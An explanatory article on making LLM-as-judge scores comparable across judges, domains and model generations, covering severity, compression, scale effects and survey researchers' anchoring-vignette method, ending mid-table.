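# Making LLM-as-judge scores comparable across judges, domains and model generations

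## What does a score from an LLM judge measure?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades work such as another model's answer, a student's essay, a conversation or a slide deck, usually with a number on a fixed scale. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), LLM judges are attractive because they can grade many items without human annotators and write out their reasons for each grade.

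In pointwise grading, the simplest arrangement, the judge sees one item at a time. A typical prompt in the *Guide* tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, rate one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and write its reasoning before the number. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two items and says which is better. This avoids the need for a scale, but *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that it cannot show when both items are bad.

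Many judges also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels attached. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as facts the reply must include or jargon it should avoid. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the judge checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is the total for the criteria met compared with the maximum possible.

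A judge includes the prompt and settings as well as the model, and *JudgeMoE* (2026) adds the score range and the rule for extracting the score. The extraction rule can change the score. One rule takes the grade the model prints. Another averages all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives a probability of 55% to a 7 and 45% to an 8, the first rule will usually return 7 and the second returns 7.45.

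Public leaderboards rank models by such grades, and companies use them in release tests. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 simulated investigations of each model it compared and had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, score the transcripts on several dozen dimensions with a maximum of 10. In training, a grade can serve as the reward that the model learns to increase. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, note growing interest in rubric grading for training in fields where answers are hard to verify. LLM judges can also grade schoolwork. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges mark practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, using the official rubric, which covers five competencies and gives a total of 0 to 1000.

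### Quality, thresholds and scale use

In all these cases, the person reading the grade wants to know how good the work is. Researchers who study tests and ratings call this latent quality, the level of quality behind the grade, which nobody observes directly. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes the grading of text by language models as this kind of measurement, in which an object has a latent property, an instrument probes that property, and a rater produces the number.

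Suppose judges A and B perceive exactly the same quality in an essay, but A gives it a 6 and B gives it an 8. They differ in scale use, which is how a judge turns perceived quality into a grade. "Perceived quality" here means whatever internal estimate the grade depends on.

It helps to picture quality as a position on a line, with a mark at each point where a judge moves from one grade to the next. These marks are the judge's thresholds. If the essay sits at 7.0 on the line, judge A may need 7.5 before it gives a 7, while judge B gives an 8 to anything between 6.8 and 7.9. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the grades of several LLM judges, states the same idea in probabilities, since a judge may fall on either side of a threshold when an item lies close to it:

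$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i - \beta_{j,k})$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the latent quality of item $i$, $Y_{ij}$ is the grade that judge $j$ gives it, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The judge has a 50% chance of giving grade $k$ or better when $\theta_i = \beta_{j,k}/\alpha_j$, so $\beta_{j,k}/\alpha_j$ is the threshold for grade $k$ in units of quality. The number $\alpha_j$ describes how sharply the judge's grades respond to quality. Each judge has its own $\alpha$ and thresholds, but $\theta_i$ is the same for every judge.

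A judge whose thresholds are all high is severe, meaning it generally grades lower than a reference does. Severity has no meaning without a stated reference. Sunkavalli used pooled human scores as the reference, then repeated the calculation with the average of the twelve judges. This moved the zero point but did not change the order of the judges or the distance between the harshest and the most lenient.

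A judge compresses its scores when it uses too narrow a range of grades, so that weak and strong work score too close together. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) illustrates this with two judges on a five-point scale, one of which uses all five grades while the other never goes below 3. Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order. This happened when Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. On the most extreme questions (about dehumanization, violence and genocide), it was as if "agree" were harder to reach than "strongly agree". The models still agreed well with one another on most questions, including the one about violence, so good agreement between judges doesn't prove that the scale works.

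### Offset, slope and noise

For much of what follows a simpler model will do. It treats a grade as a straight-line function of perceived quality:

$$g_{ij} = a_j + b_j q_i + e_{ij}$$

A judge's grade is offset + slope × perceived quality + noise. The offset $a_j$ and slope $b_j$ depend on the judge, the quality $q_i$ depends on the item, and the noise $e_{ij}$ is the chance variation when the judge grades the same item again. A judge that matches the reference has an offset of 0 and a slope of 1. A judge with a slope of 1 and a negative offset is severe, grading every item lower than the reference by the same amount on average.

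A slope below 1 compresses the scores, so a judge's severity depends on the quality of the work. For example, a judge with an offset of 3 and a slope of 0.5 gives a 4 to work of quality 2 and a 7 to work of quality 8, which makes it lenient with weak work and severe with strong work.

Suppose a judge returns a 6. The work's quality may be 6 and the judge may be accurate. The quality may be 7, with either an offset of −1 or a random error of −1. Or the quality may be 8, with a judge that compresses its scores, with an offset of 2 and a slope of 0.5. The score gives us one equation with four unknowns (quality, offset, slope and random error), so we can't tell from it alone which explanation is right.

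Having the same judge grade one item repeatedly averages out the noise but doesn't separate the other three terms. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but did little to bring them closer to the human reference. Grading more items doesn't separate the terms either. An average score of 6 over a thousand essays fits an average quality of 6 with no offset just as well as an average quality of 7 with an offset of −1. If a second judge grades the same essays and perceives the same quality, the gap between the two sets of grades shows how their scales differ. It doesn't show which scale to trust, so someone has to pick a reference.

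The straight line also leaves something out. It gives every item a single quality that all judges perceive alike, whereas Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, start from several criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty, which each judge weights in its own way:

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ holds the assessments of item $x$ on each criterion, $w_v$ is the weights that judge version $v$ gives them, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ is an increasing function that converts the result to a score. If only $b_v$ differs between two versions, every item's score shifts in the same direction and a correction can undo the shift. If the weights differ, the two versions will rank some pairs of items in opposite orders, and no formula applied to the final scores can fix this. If $g_v$ is nearly flat, almost every item gets the same score, and no correction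 can recover the differences between them.

### Why correlation with human grades misses severity

Developers often check a judge by correlating its grades with human ones. That check cannot detect severity. In this invented example judge B is judge A plus two points, and judge C is judge A halved, plus four:

| | Human | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
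| Essay 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Essay 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Essay 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| Correlation with human | | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Essays at 7 or above | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The usual (Pearson) correlation subtracts each grader's average from that grader's grades, so adding two points to every grade doesn't affect it. It then divides by each grader's spread, which removes the slope. Rank correlation uses only the order of the items, so any change that preserves the order, linear or not, leaves it the same. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) uses this property, because its linear correction has a positive slope and so cannot harm a judge's rank correlation with humans.

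For the same reason, a high correlation is weak evidence about the level of the grades. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared its metrics with expert assessments of 72 reports and found rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.83. Those correlations would be identical if every metric score were ten points lower. The benchmark also compared judges' individual verdicts with human labels, and a judge's severity can affect that comparison. *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, found that its automatic judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.84 and 0.91 with human scores but were about ten percentage points lower.

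Some agreement statistics do respond to severity. Weighted kappa, which is common in essay scoring, falls when one rater grades much lower than another. But as Sunkavalli notes, a kappa of 0.30 doesn't show whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient, or by how much, which anyone who wants to correct the judge needs to know.

Differences in how judges use the scale don't explain all of their disagreement, though. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges graded the same 200 samples. On several metrics, they agreed about as poorly on the order of the samples as on the absolute scores. If the judges had differed only in offset and slope, they would have ordered the samples the same way, apart from noise.

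### Judges, domains and generations

People compare LLM grades across three kinds of boundary, and each raises its own problem.

Different judges can grade the same work with the same rubric. OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 when it reported a HealthBench score of 67.1% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic used the same grader for all the Claude models in its chart, so their scores can be compared with each other, but the 67.1% may not be comparable with a score from GPT-4.1.

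When one judge grades work in different domains, a 7 for a legal memo may not mean the same as a 7 for a poem. The offset and slope may change with the material. The two scores may also refer to different qualities, since memos and poems are good for different reasons.

Comparisons between generations are more complicated because the judge, the models being judged, or both can change. If a newer judge grades old answers, the scores can move even though the answers haven't changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this as a problem of validity. If the judge stays the same and newer models produce the work, the judge may be grading material unlike anything it has graded before. Often both change together. Suppose last year's judge gave last year's model an average of 7.0, and this year's judge gives this year's model 7.4. If the new judge is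 0.8 points more lenient, the new model is 0.4 points worse than the old one, despite its higher score.

Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* describes a toolbox in which a judge model scores test transcripts. The company has used it in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In the Opus 5 release document, the company warns that the absolute scores are often difficult to interpret, partly because they reflect the mix of scenarios, and that they are mainly useful for comparing models. Such comparisons work when the same judge scores the models on the same scenarios, so scores from successive release documents can be compared only if neither the judge nor the scenarios have changed.

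### Which decisions need comparable scores

Any decision with a cutoff depends on the absolute level of the scores. In the table above, a pass mark of 7 lets through one essay under judge A and three under judge B. Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026) found the same effect in *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, where each judge could mark any of seventeen banking presentations as ready to send. Three lenient judges passed nine or ten of them, and three strict ones passed none. Cutoffs also tend to stay in use after the judge changes. Zhang and Yang describe automated pipelines that replace the judge when a newer model comes out but keep the old score threshold.

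A headline score can depend on a cutoff that readers may not notice. In Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark, a judge marks each task against a list of criteria (the median is 56 per task), and the task counts as a success only if every criterion passes. Claude Opus 5 met 93.74% of the criteria on average but succeeded on only 23.58% of the tasks. With so many criteria per task, a judge that is only slightly stricter on each one could probably lower the success rate substantially.

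Scores also need a stable level when they are used to track trends or compare results between papers. Sunkavalli warns that on a school's dashboard, a change of judge version can look like a gain or loss in learning. Züfle and colleagues call comparisons between papers unreliable because research groups rarely use the same judge. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) adds that reward modeling and educational feedback also require calibrated absolute scores.

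Choosing the best of several candidates asks for much less, provided one judge grades them all. Leaving noise aside, the difference between two grades is then

$$(a_j + b_j q_1) - (a_j + b_j q_2) = b_j(q_1 - q_2)$$

and the offset has gone. As long as the slope is positive, the better item gets the higher grade. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for responding to cyberattacks, one of three judges graded lower than the others, but it did so for all models alike and the ranking was unaffected. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports something similar for two judges that scored 2,070 runs of AI agents: their absolute scores differed, yet once averaged for each configuration the scores correlated at 0.95 or higher.

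The size of a lead is less reliable than its direction because it still depends on the judge's slope. A judge with a slope of 0.5 reports half the gap that a judge with a slope of 1 does. The offset cancels only if the same judge grades every model. When different judges grade different models, a model with a lenient judge can outrank a better one with a strict judge, as *Accounting for Bias* warns. Any judge will also find it hard to rank entries of similar quality. Among seven of the judges in the banking study, the median rank correlation between pairs of judges was 0.63 for the first round of presentations, which differed widely in quality, and 0.30 for a later round, when the presentations had become more alike.

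## How differently do LLM judges use the same scale?

The most direct way to measure differences in scale use is a crossed design, in which every judge grades every item. A gap between judges' average grades then can't be due to one judge getting better items. Human graders rarely have time for this, but LLM judges can do it cheaply. Sunkavalli collected more than 110,000 responses for about $460.

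The study covers 2,377 essays. The 977 Portuguese ones are ENEM practice essays on eight topics. The 1,400 English ones are school essays, 350 from each of four writing tasks in the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition for essay-scoring software. The twelve judges are six of Anthropic's Claude models, three of Amazon's Nova models, two of Meta's Llama models, and Qwen3-32B. Each judge graded every essay at least three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 graded only the Portuguese essays because the provider withdrew access partway through the study. The judges had to answer in at most 100 tokens, so they couldn't write out their reasoning before grading. Judges that reason first may behave differently.

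Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data. With twelve judges and dozens of possible comparisons, some striking result would probably appear by chance, and preregistration makes it harder to single that result out afterwards. The severity results below come from the preregistered tests, but the compression results are exploratory.

### Severity on the same essays

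On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1000, the most lenient and harshest judges differ by 219 points on average. Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below them. The other ten judges averaged 23 to 148 points below. An ENEM total is the sum of five competency grades, each given in steps of 40, so 219 points is slightly more than one step on every competency.

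The judges' correlations with the human scores all lie between .47 and .56. Llama 3.3 70B and Sonnet 4.6 have correlations of .50 and .53, which don't show that one grades 219 points lower than the other. The correlations are fairly low partly because the human scores are noisy. These scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about who graded which essay.

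The English essays have a better reference, since two trained raters graded each one independently. In this table, severity is the judge's average distance from the two raters' average, as a percentage of the score range:

| English set | Most severe judge | Least severe judge | Spread among judges | Gap between trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −42.3% | Nova 2 Lite, −9.3% | 33% | 0.7% |
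| 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −26.7% | Nova 2 Lite, −4.4% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 7 | Llama 4 Maverick, −38.9% | Nova Pro, −23.9% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 8 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −24.5% | Qwen3-32B, −1.1% | 23% | 1.0% |

Comparing the last two columns exaggerates the contrast, because the range across eleven judges will usually be wider than the gap between two raters. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'. This is a demanding standard because training is meant to make raters score alike. Teachers who had only read the rubric would probably differ by more than 1%.

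All eleven judges were harsher than the humans on all four English sets, but LLM judges can also be more generous than humans. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored answers higher than human experts did, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored them about one percentage point lower. The ranking of judges by generosity can also change between tasks. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, Haiku 4.5 was the most generous of three Claude judges, followed by Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On Sunkavalli's English essays, the order was reversed.

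Differences can also be small when the rubric leaves little to interpret. In *SecRespond*, the cyberattack benchmark, the judges scored specific checkpoints from 0 to 3 or 0 to 2. Their scores were within one point of a security expert's on 98% of the checkpoints. That is easy to achieve on such short scales, but the average error was only 0.15 points.

### How much of the variation comes from the judge?

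Because the Portuguese design is complete and includes repeated grading, Sunkavalli could divide the variation in grades by source. Leaving aside the small effects of essay topic, the grade that judge $j$ gives essay $i$ on repetition $r$ is

$$g_{ijr} = \mu + u_i + s_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how far the essay stands above or below it, $s_j$ is the judge's general tendency to grade high or low, $d_{ij}$ is the judge's particular reaction to this essay, and $e_{ijr}$ is the noise. The variances of these terms add up to the total:

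| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Essay (within a topic) | 56.7% | 117 |
| Judge | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repetition | 7.8% | 43 |
| Topic | 3.5% | 29 |
| Judge by topic | 1.0% | 16 |

The judge share reflects differences in severity, and adding its own constant to each judge's grades would remove it. The repetition share is noise, and averaging repeated grades reduces it.

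The judge-by-essay share is harder to correct. It is the disagreement that remains after allowing for each judge's severity and averaging out the noise. For example, one judge may consistently rate an essay 60 points higher than that judge's usual severity would predict. A correction could remove the part that comes from differences in slope, but not any part that comes from judges weighting the criteria differently.

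Topic and essay together account for 60.2% of the variance, and the other 39.8% depends on which judge graded the essay and on which occasion. Severity makes up about 42% of this unwanted variance, so even a perfect correction for severity would leave more than half of it. In Sunkavalli's calibration tests, judge-specific disagreement also remained after the offset was removed. The table doesn't show any severity that the judges share, because it compares them only with one another. On average, the twelve judges graded 88 points below the human scores.

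The percentages don't carry over to other sets of work. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulates a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% on yes-or-no verdicts. A standard reliability coefficient for that judge ranges from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differ in quality. Similarly, if Sunkavalli had chosen essays of nearly equal quality, the judge's share would have been larger without any change in the judges. The standard deviations in points are safer to compare.

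### Compression

Severity can also vary with the quality of the work. On the ENEM essays, the judges graded the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern would appear even if the judges did not compress the scale, so their compression is less severe than it looks.

The reason is regression to the mean. Suppose an essay that deserves 400 gets a 300 from a human grader by bad luck. It lands in the weakest group, where an accurate judge will seem to overrate it by 100 points. Essays that were graded too high by luck land in the strongest group, where the same judge will seem too harsh. Sorting essays by a noisy score and then comparing the judge with that same score will always make the judge's scores look somewhat compressed.

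The two trained raters on the English essays allow a fairer test. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors had no influence on the sorting. All eleven judges still became more severe as the essays got better on sets 1 and 7. The median effect was 0.72 points on set 1, where scores span 5 points, and 3.28 points on set 7, where they span 12. There was no compression on set 2, and the judges were relatively more lenient toward the stronger essays on set 8, which consists of long narratives.

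Compression occurs on some tasks, but it can't be assumed for a new one, and the ENEM figures are best read as upper limits. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines the same tendency in clinical scoring, where errors at the ends of the scale matter most because they can change a screening decision.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case. Models graded Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps, and in a set of 15 grades Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two values, 3.5 and 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was in turning an assessment into a number. Over a larger set of 150 grades, its average was a moderate-looking 5.03, but it never gave a 5.

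### Scores crowded near the top

LLM judges often give scores mostly near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave twelve judges 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. The judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and some, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

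High grades aren't necessarily wrong, since many of the rejected answers may be good. But crowding produces ties. A longer scale reduces them, though the extra grades don't always carry information, as two of the judges illustrate:

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
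| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With the longer scale, Llama's share of correct orderings rose by 11 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 4. InternLM's shares of correct and wrong orderings rose by about the same amount, so breaking its ties at random would have worked as well. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the printed grade worked better. Girrbach and colleagues found that this or a similar use of the model's probabilities raised average accuracy on such pairs by up to 5 percentage points.

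How closely scores crowd together depends on the judge as well as the work. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges put most of their grades near 10, while two judges from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family used much of the scale.

### Rubric wording and temperature

All these measurements describe a model with a particular prompt. To see how much the wording matters, Sunkavalli had eleven judges grade some of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric and compared how the judges ranked by severity both times. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In Portuguese, tau was .89, which means that about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places. In English it was .56, or about 12 pairs, well below the preregistered standard of .8.

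The size of the differences among judges was more stable than their order from harshest to most lenient. On the first English set, the spread was 33% of the score range with the original rubric and 26% with the paraphrase. So it is fairly safe to say that these judges differ widely on English essays, but not that a given model is the harshest. Scores also shifted when the judges gave the ENEM essays one overall score instead of five competency grades. Some judges became much harsher and others more lenient, by up to about 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores.

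The order of the questions can also shift a judge's thresholds. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order in their hate-speech survey, putting genocide first and general sentiment last. Most of the nine models became less likely to pick the more hateful of two neighboring answers, and for GPT-OSS 120B the odds of doing so fell by almost half. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models.

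Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, adds noise to a judge's scores but hardly moves their average. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 changed severity by at most 9 points out of 1000 for each of the eleven judges Sunkavalli tested. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge graded 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of its repeated grades rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but its average grades had a rank correlation of about .88 with the true order at all three temperatures.

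The noise can still matter for a single grade. At temperature 0.7, the most consistent judges in Girrbach and colleagues' study gave their own most common grade only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

### The length of the scale

A judge that gives an answer 4 out of 5 won't necessarily give it 8 out of 10 or 80 out of 100. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges score on three scales and converted the scores to a common range. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one set of scores is higher than the other. A judge's scores on the three scales agreed well for toxicity ratings (0.95 on average). Agreement was lower for open-ended answers from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, averaging 0.74 across judges and 0.48 for the weakest judge.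 Some of the disagreement may be ordinary noise, since the judges ran at temperature 1.

Twelve graduate students also graded 150 of the items on every scale. Agreement between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. These gaps are small, and the best scale varied by task (on MT-Bench, it was 0–10). The results support keeping one scale throughout a comparison more than they support any particular scale.

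A scale's endpoints also affect the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical ranges and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Changing the range from 0–5 moved 14.2% of the scores by more than 10 points. Few people would choose some of the ranges, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but familiar scales also produced different scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, the average converted score was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100.

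A preference for round numbers seems to explain the largest shifts. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the top mark 78.9% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0 58.5% of the time, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems. On Arena-Hard the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because it is less obvious which answers deserve full marks.

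Stronger judges' scores usually shifted less when the scale had an unusual range. When Kim and colleagues changed the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### Severity and the choice of judge

Since severity lowers weighted kappa, it might lead developers to pick the wrong judge. A judge that orders essays well but grades harshly could get a lower kappa than one that orders them less well but has an average closer to the human average. In a preregistered test, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the ENEM essays, subtracted it from the judge's grades on the other half, and checked whether the ranking of judges by kappa changed.

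Correcting for severity reversed the order of sixteen pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was only .029 in kappa. Sunkavalli repeated the analysis with the severity corrections shuffled among the judges to estimate what chance alone could produce. A reversal had to exceed .107 to count as evidence of an effect, and none did. The test could still have missed a moderate effect, because the judges' kappas on the full set of essays ranged only from .18 to .38.

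Even if severity rarely changes which judge agrees best with humans, that judge's scores still need correcting before anyone applies a cutoff to them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at .56, but graded the essays 147 points too low on average.

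## How do anchoring vignettes correct for scale use in surveys?

Survey researchers dealt with differences in scale use long before LLM judges existed. The economist Amartya Sen described an example in 2002. Kerala had the highest literacy and longest life expectancy of all the Indian states, yet its residents reported by far the most illness. Residents of states like Bihar, where life expectancy was low and medical care poor, reported the least. Americans reported even higher rates of the same illnesses than Keralites. Taken at face value, these answers would imply that Bihar was the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

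People's survey answers about their health depend both on their health and on what they count as an illness. A crossed design can't separate the two, because each respondent rates their own health and nobody else can rate it for them. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way around this. Respondents rate themselves and several hypothetical people, described in short texts called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale. Every respondent rates the same hypothetical people, so this part of the survey is a crossed design even though the self-ratings are not.

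Anchoring vignettes have a forerunner in political science. In 1977 Aldrich and McKelvey published a method that used voters' answers about where candidates stood on an issue to adjust the voters' descriptions of their own positions, and they applied it to the presidential elections of 1968 and 1972. A candidate has the same position whichever voter we ask, so voters who place the candidate differently may be using the scale differently. The method's weakness, as King and colleagues point out, is that candidates often try to look different to different voters. With vignettes, the researcher writes the reference points and can make them as clear as possible.

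### Rating Alison, Jane and Moses

The main example in the 2004 paper is political efficacy, roughly, how much influence people have over their government. It uses five vignettes about people who lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Jane could vote for a party that has made the same promise, but thinks it would be futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, feels that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. The other two, Imelda and Toshiro, rank on either side of Jane.

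After each vignette, respondents rate how much say the person described has in getting the government to address issues that interest that person. The answers run from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). Respondents also rate themselves on the same question and scale.

The vignettes also define what the survey measures. These vignettes mostly vary in how much a person can achieve through elections, so the corrected answers describe only that kind of influence. Measuring influence through personal connections, such as a relative in a ministry, would require a separate set.

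King and colleagues recommend asking for the self-rating first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. If the vignettes appear in order from most to least influence, respondents may put one in each category, according to *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), an FAQ on the method. They would then be using the scale differently for the vignettes than for themselves. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (2010) questions the advice to put the self-rating first, arguing that it can be useful for vignettes to influence a later self-rating because they help explain what the question means.

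The vignettes should also leave out anything that doesn't bear on the quality being measured. Where possible, the researchers changed the names to suit each respondent's culture and sex. The aim is for respondents to imagine someone like themselves in every way except that quality, so that they judge that person by the standard they apply to themselves.

### Response consistency and vignette equivalence

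The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the answer categories for a given question in the same way when rating themselves as when rating the hypothetical people. Different people may still use the categories differently, and one person may use them differently for another question. In King and colleagues' example, the assumption would fail if people who feel inferior to those in the vignettes required more influence to say that they themselves have "a lot of say" than to say the same of the people in the vignettes.

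The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents perceive the level described in each vignette in the same way and on the same one-dimensional scale, apart from random error that is unrelated to the quality being measured. The assumption would fail if some respondents took the vignettes to be about influence through elections, as the researchers intended, while others took one of them to be about personal connections.

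King and colleagues found another failure while testing questions about health, in a vignette about someone who can run 20 kilometers. Some people interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, so they judged this person less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometers.

To see why the two assumptions are enough, consider why people's answers differ. Self-ratings differ because people have different levels of influence, because they use the scale differently, and because of noise. If vignette equivalence holds, everyone perceives the same level in Moses, so ratings of Moses differ only because of scale use and noise. The vignettes therefore measure scale use. Response consistency then allows us to apply that measurement to the self-ratings. *Anchoring Vignettes* puts this as simple arithmetic,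 which in slightly different notation is

$$(A + D) - D = A$$

where $A$ is the person's actual level and $D$ is the effect of that person's scale use on the answer. If response consistency fails, the person's scale use has an effect $D_s$ on the self-rating and a different effect $D_v$ on the vignettes, and the result is

$$(A + D_s) - D_v = A + (D_s - D_v)$$

So even an imperfect correction helps whenever $D_s - D_v$ is closer to zero than $D_s$ is. Suppose people rate themselves 2 points too low. If they also rate the vignettes 1.5 points too low, the correction reduces the error to half a point. If they rate the vignettes 1 point too high, the correction increases the error to 3 points. *Anchoring Vignettes* plausibly assumes that the first case is much more common, since the same person with the same biases answers both questions. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting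 behavior amongst adults* tested the vignette method's two assumptions with older adults in eight countries and found that neither held between countries.

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people at the same level of the measured trait answer an item in systematically different ways. Vignettes can correct DIF that comes from the answer categories, but not DIF that arises when people understand the question itself differently. King and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a vignette describes concrete behavior, which careful writing and testing can make clear, while an answer category like "some say" is hard to define precisely.

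### Ranking respondents among the vignettes

The simplest correction discards the numbers on the scale and keeps only the respondent's position relative to the vignettes. Let $y$ be a person's self-rating and $z_1, \dots, z_J$ that person's ratings of the $J$ vignettes, from the lowest level to the highest. If the person has rated the vignettes in the expected order, with no ties, the corrected value is

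$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y < z_1 \\ 2 & \text{if } y = z_1 \\ 3 & \text{if } z_1 < y < z_2 \\ \;\vdots & \\ 2J+1 & \text{if } y > z_J \end{cases}$$

With $J$ vignettes there are $J$ ways to tie with one and $J + 1$ gaps below, between and above them, which makes $2J + 1$ categories. Here are two invented respondents and three of the vignettes:

| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self-rating | $C$ |
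|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Both respondents say they have "some say", but the first rates Jane's influence above that and the second rates it below. Since Jane is the same person in both interviews, the second respondent has more influence than the first, if the two assumptions hold and we ignore noise.

Real answers are less tidy. Respondents often give two vignettes the same rating or put them in the wrong order, and then more than one line of the definition can be true at once. In that case, $C$ becomes a range from the lowest true line to the highest. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, worked out all thirteen cases for two vignettes, which Wand, King and Lau, in *anchors*, an article about their software for the method, reprint:

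| Expected order | $C$ | Tied vignettes | $C$ | Reversed order | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y < z_1 < z_2$ | 1 | $y < z_1 = z_2$ | 1 | $y < z_2 < z_1$ | 1 |
| $y = z_1 < z_2$ | 2 | $y = z_1 = z_2$ | 2–4 | $y = z_2 < z_1$ | 1–4 |
| $z_1 < y < z_2$ | 3 | $z_1 = z_2 < y$ | 5 | $z_2 < y < z_1$ | 1–5 |
| $z_1 < y = z_2$ | 4 | | | $z_2 < y = z_1$ | 2–5 |
| $z_1 < z_2 < y$ | 5 | | | $z_2 < z_1 < y$ | 5 |

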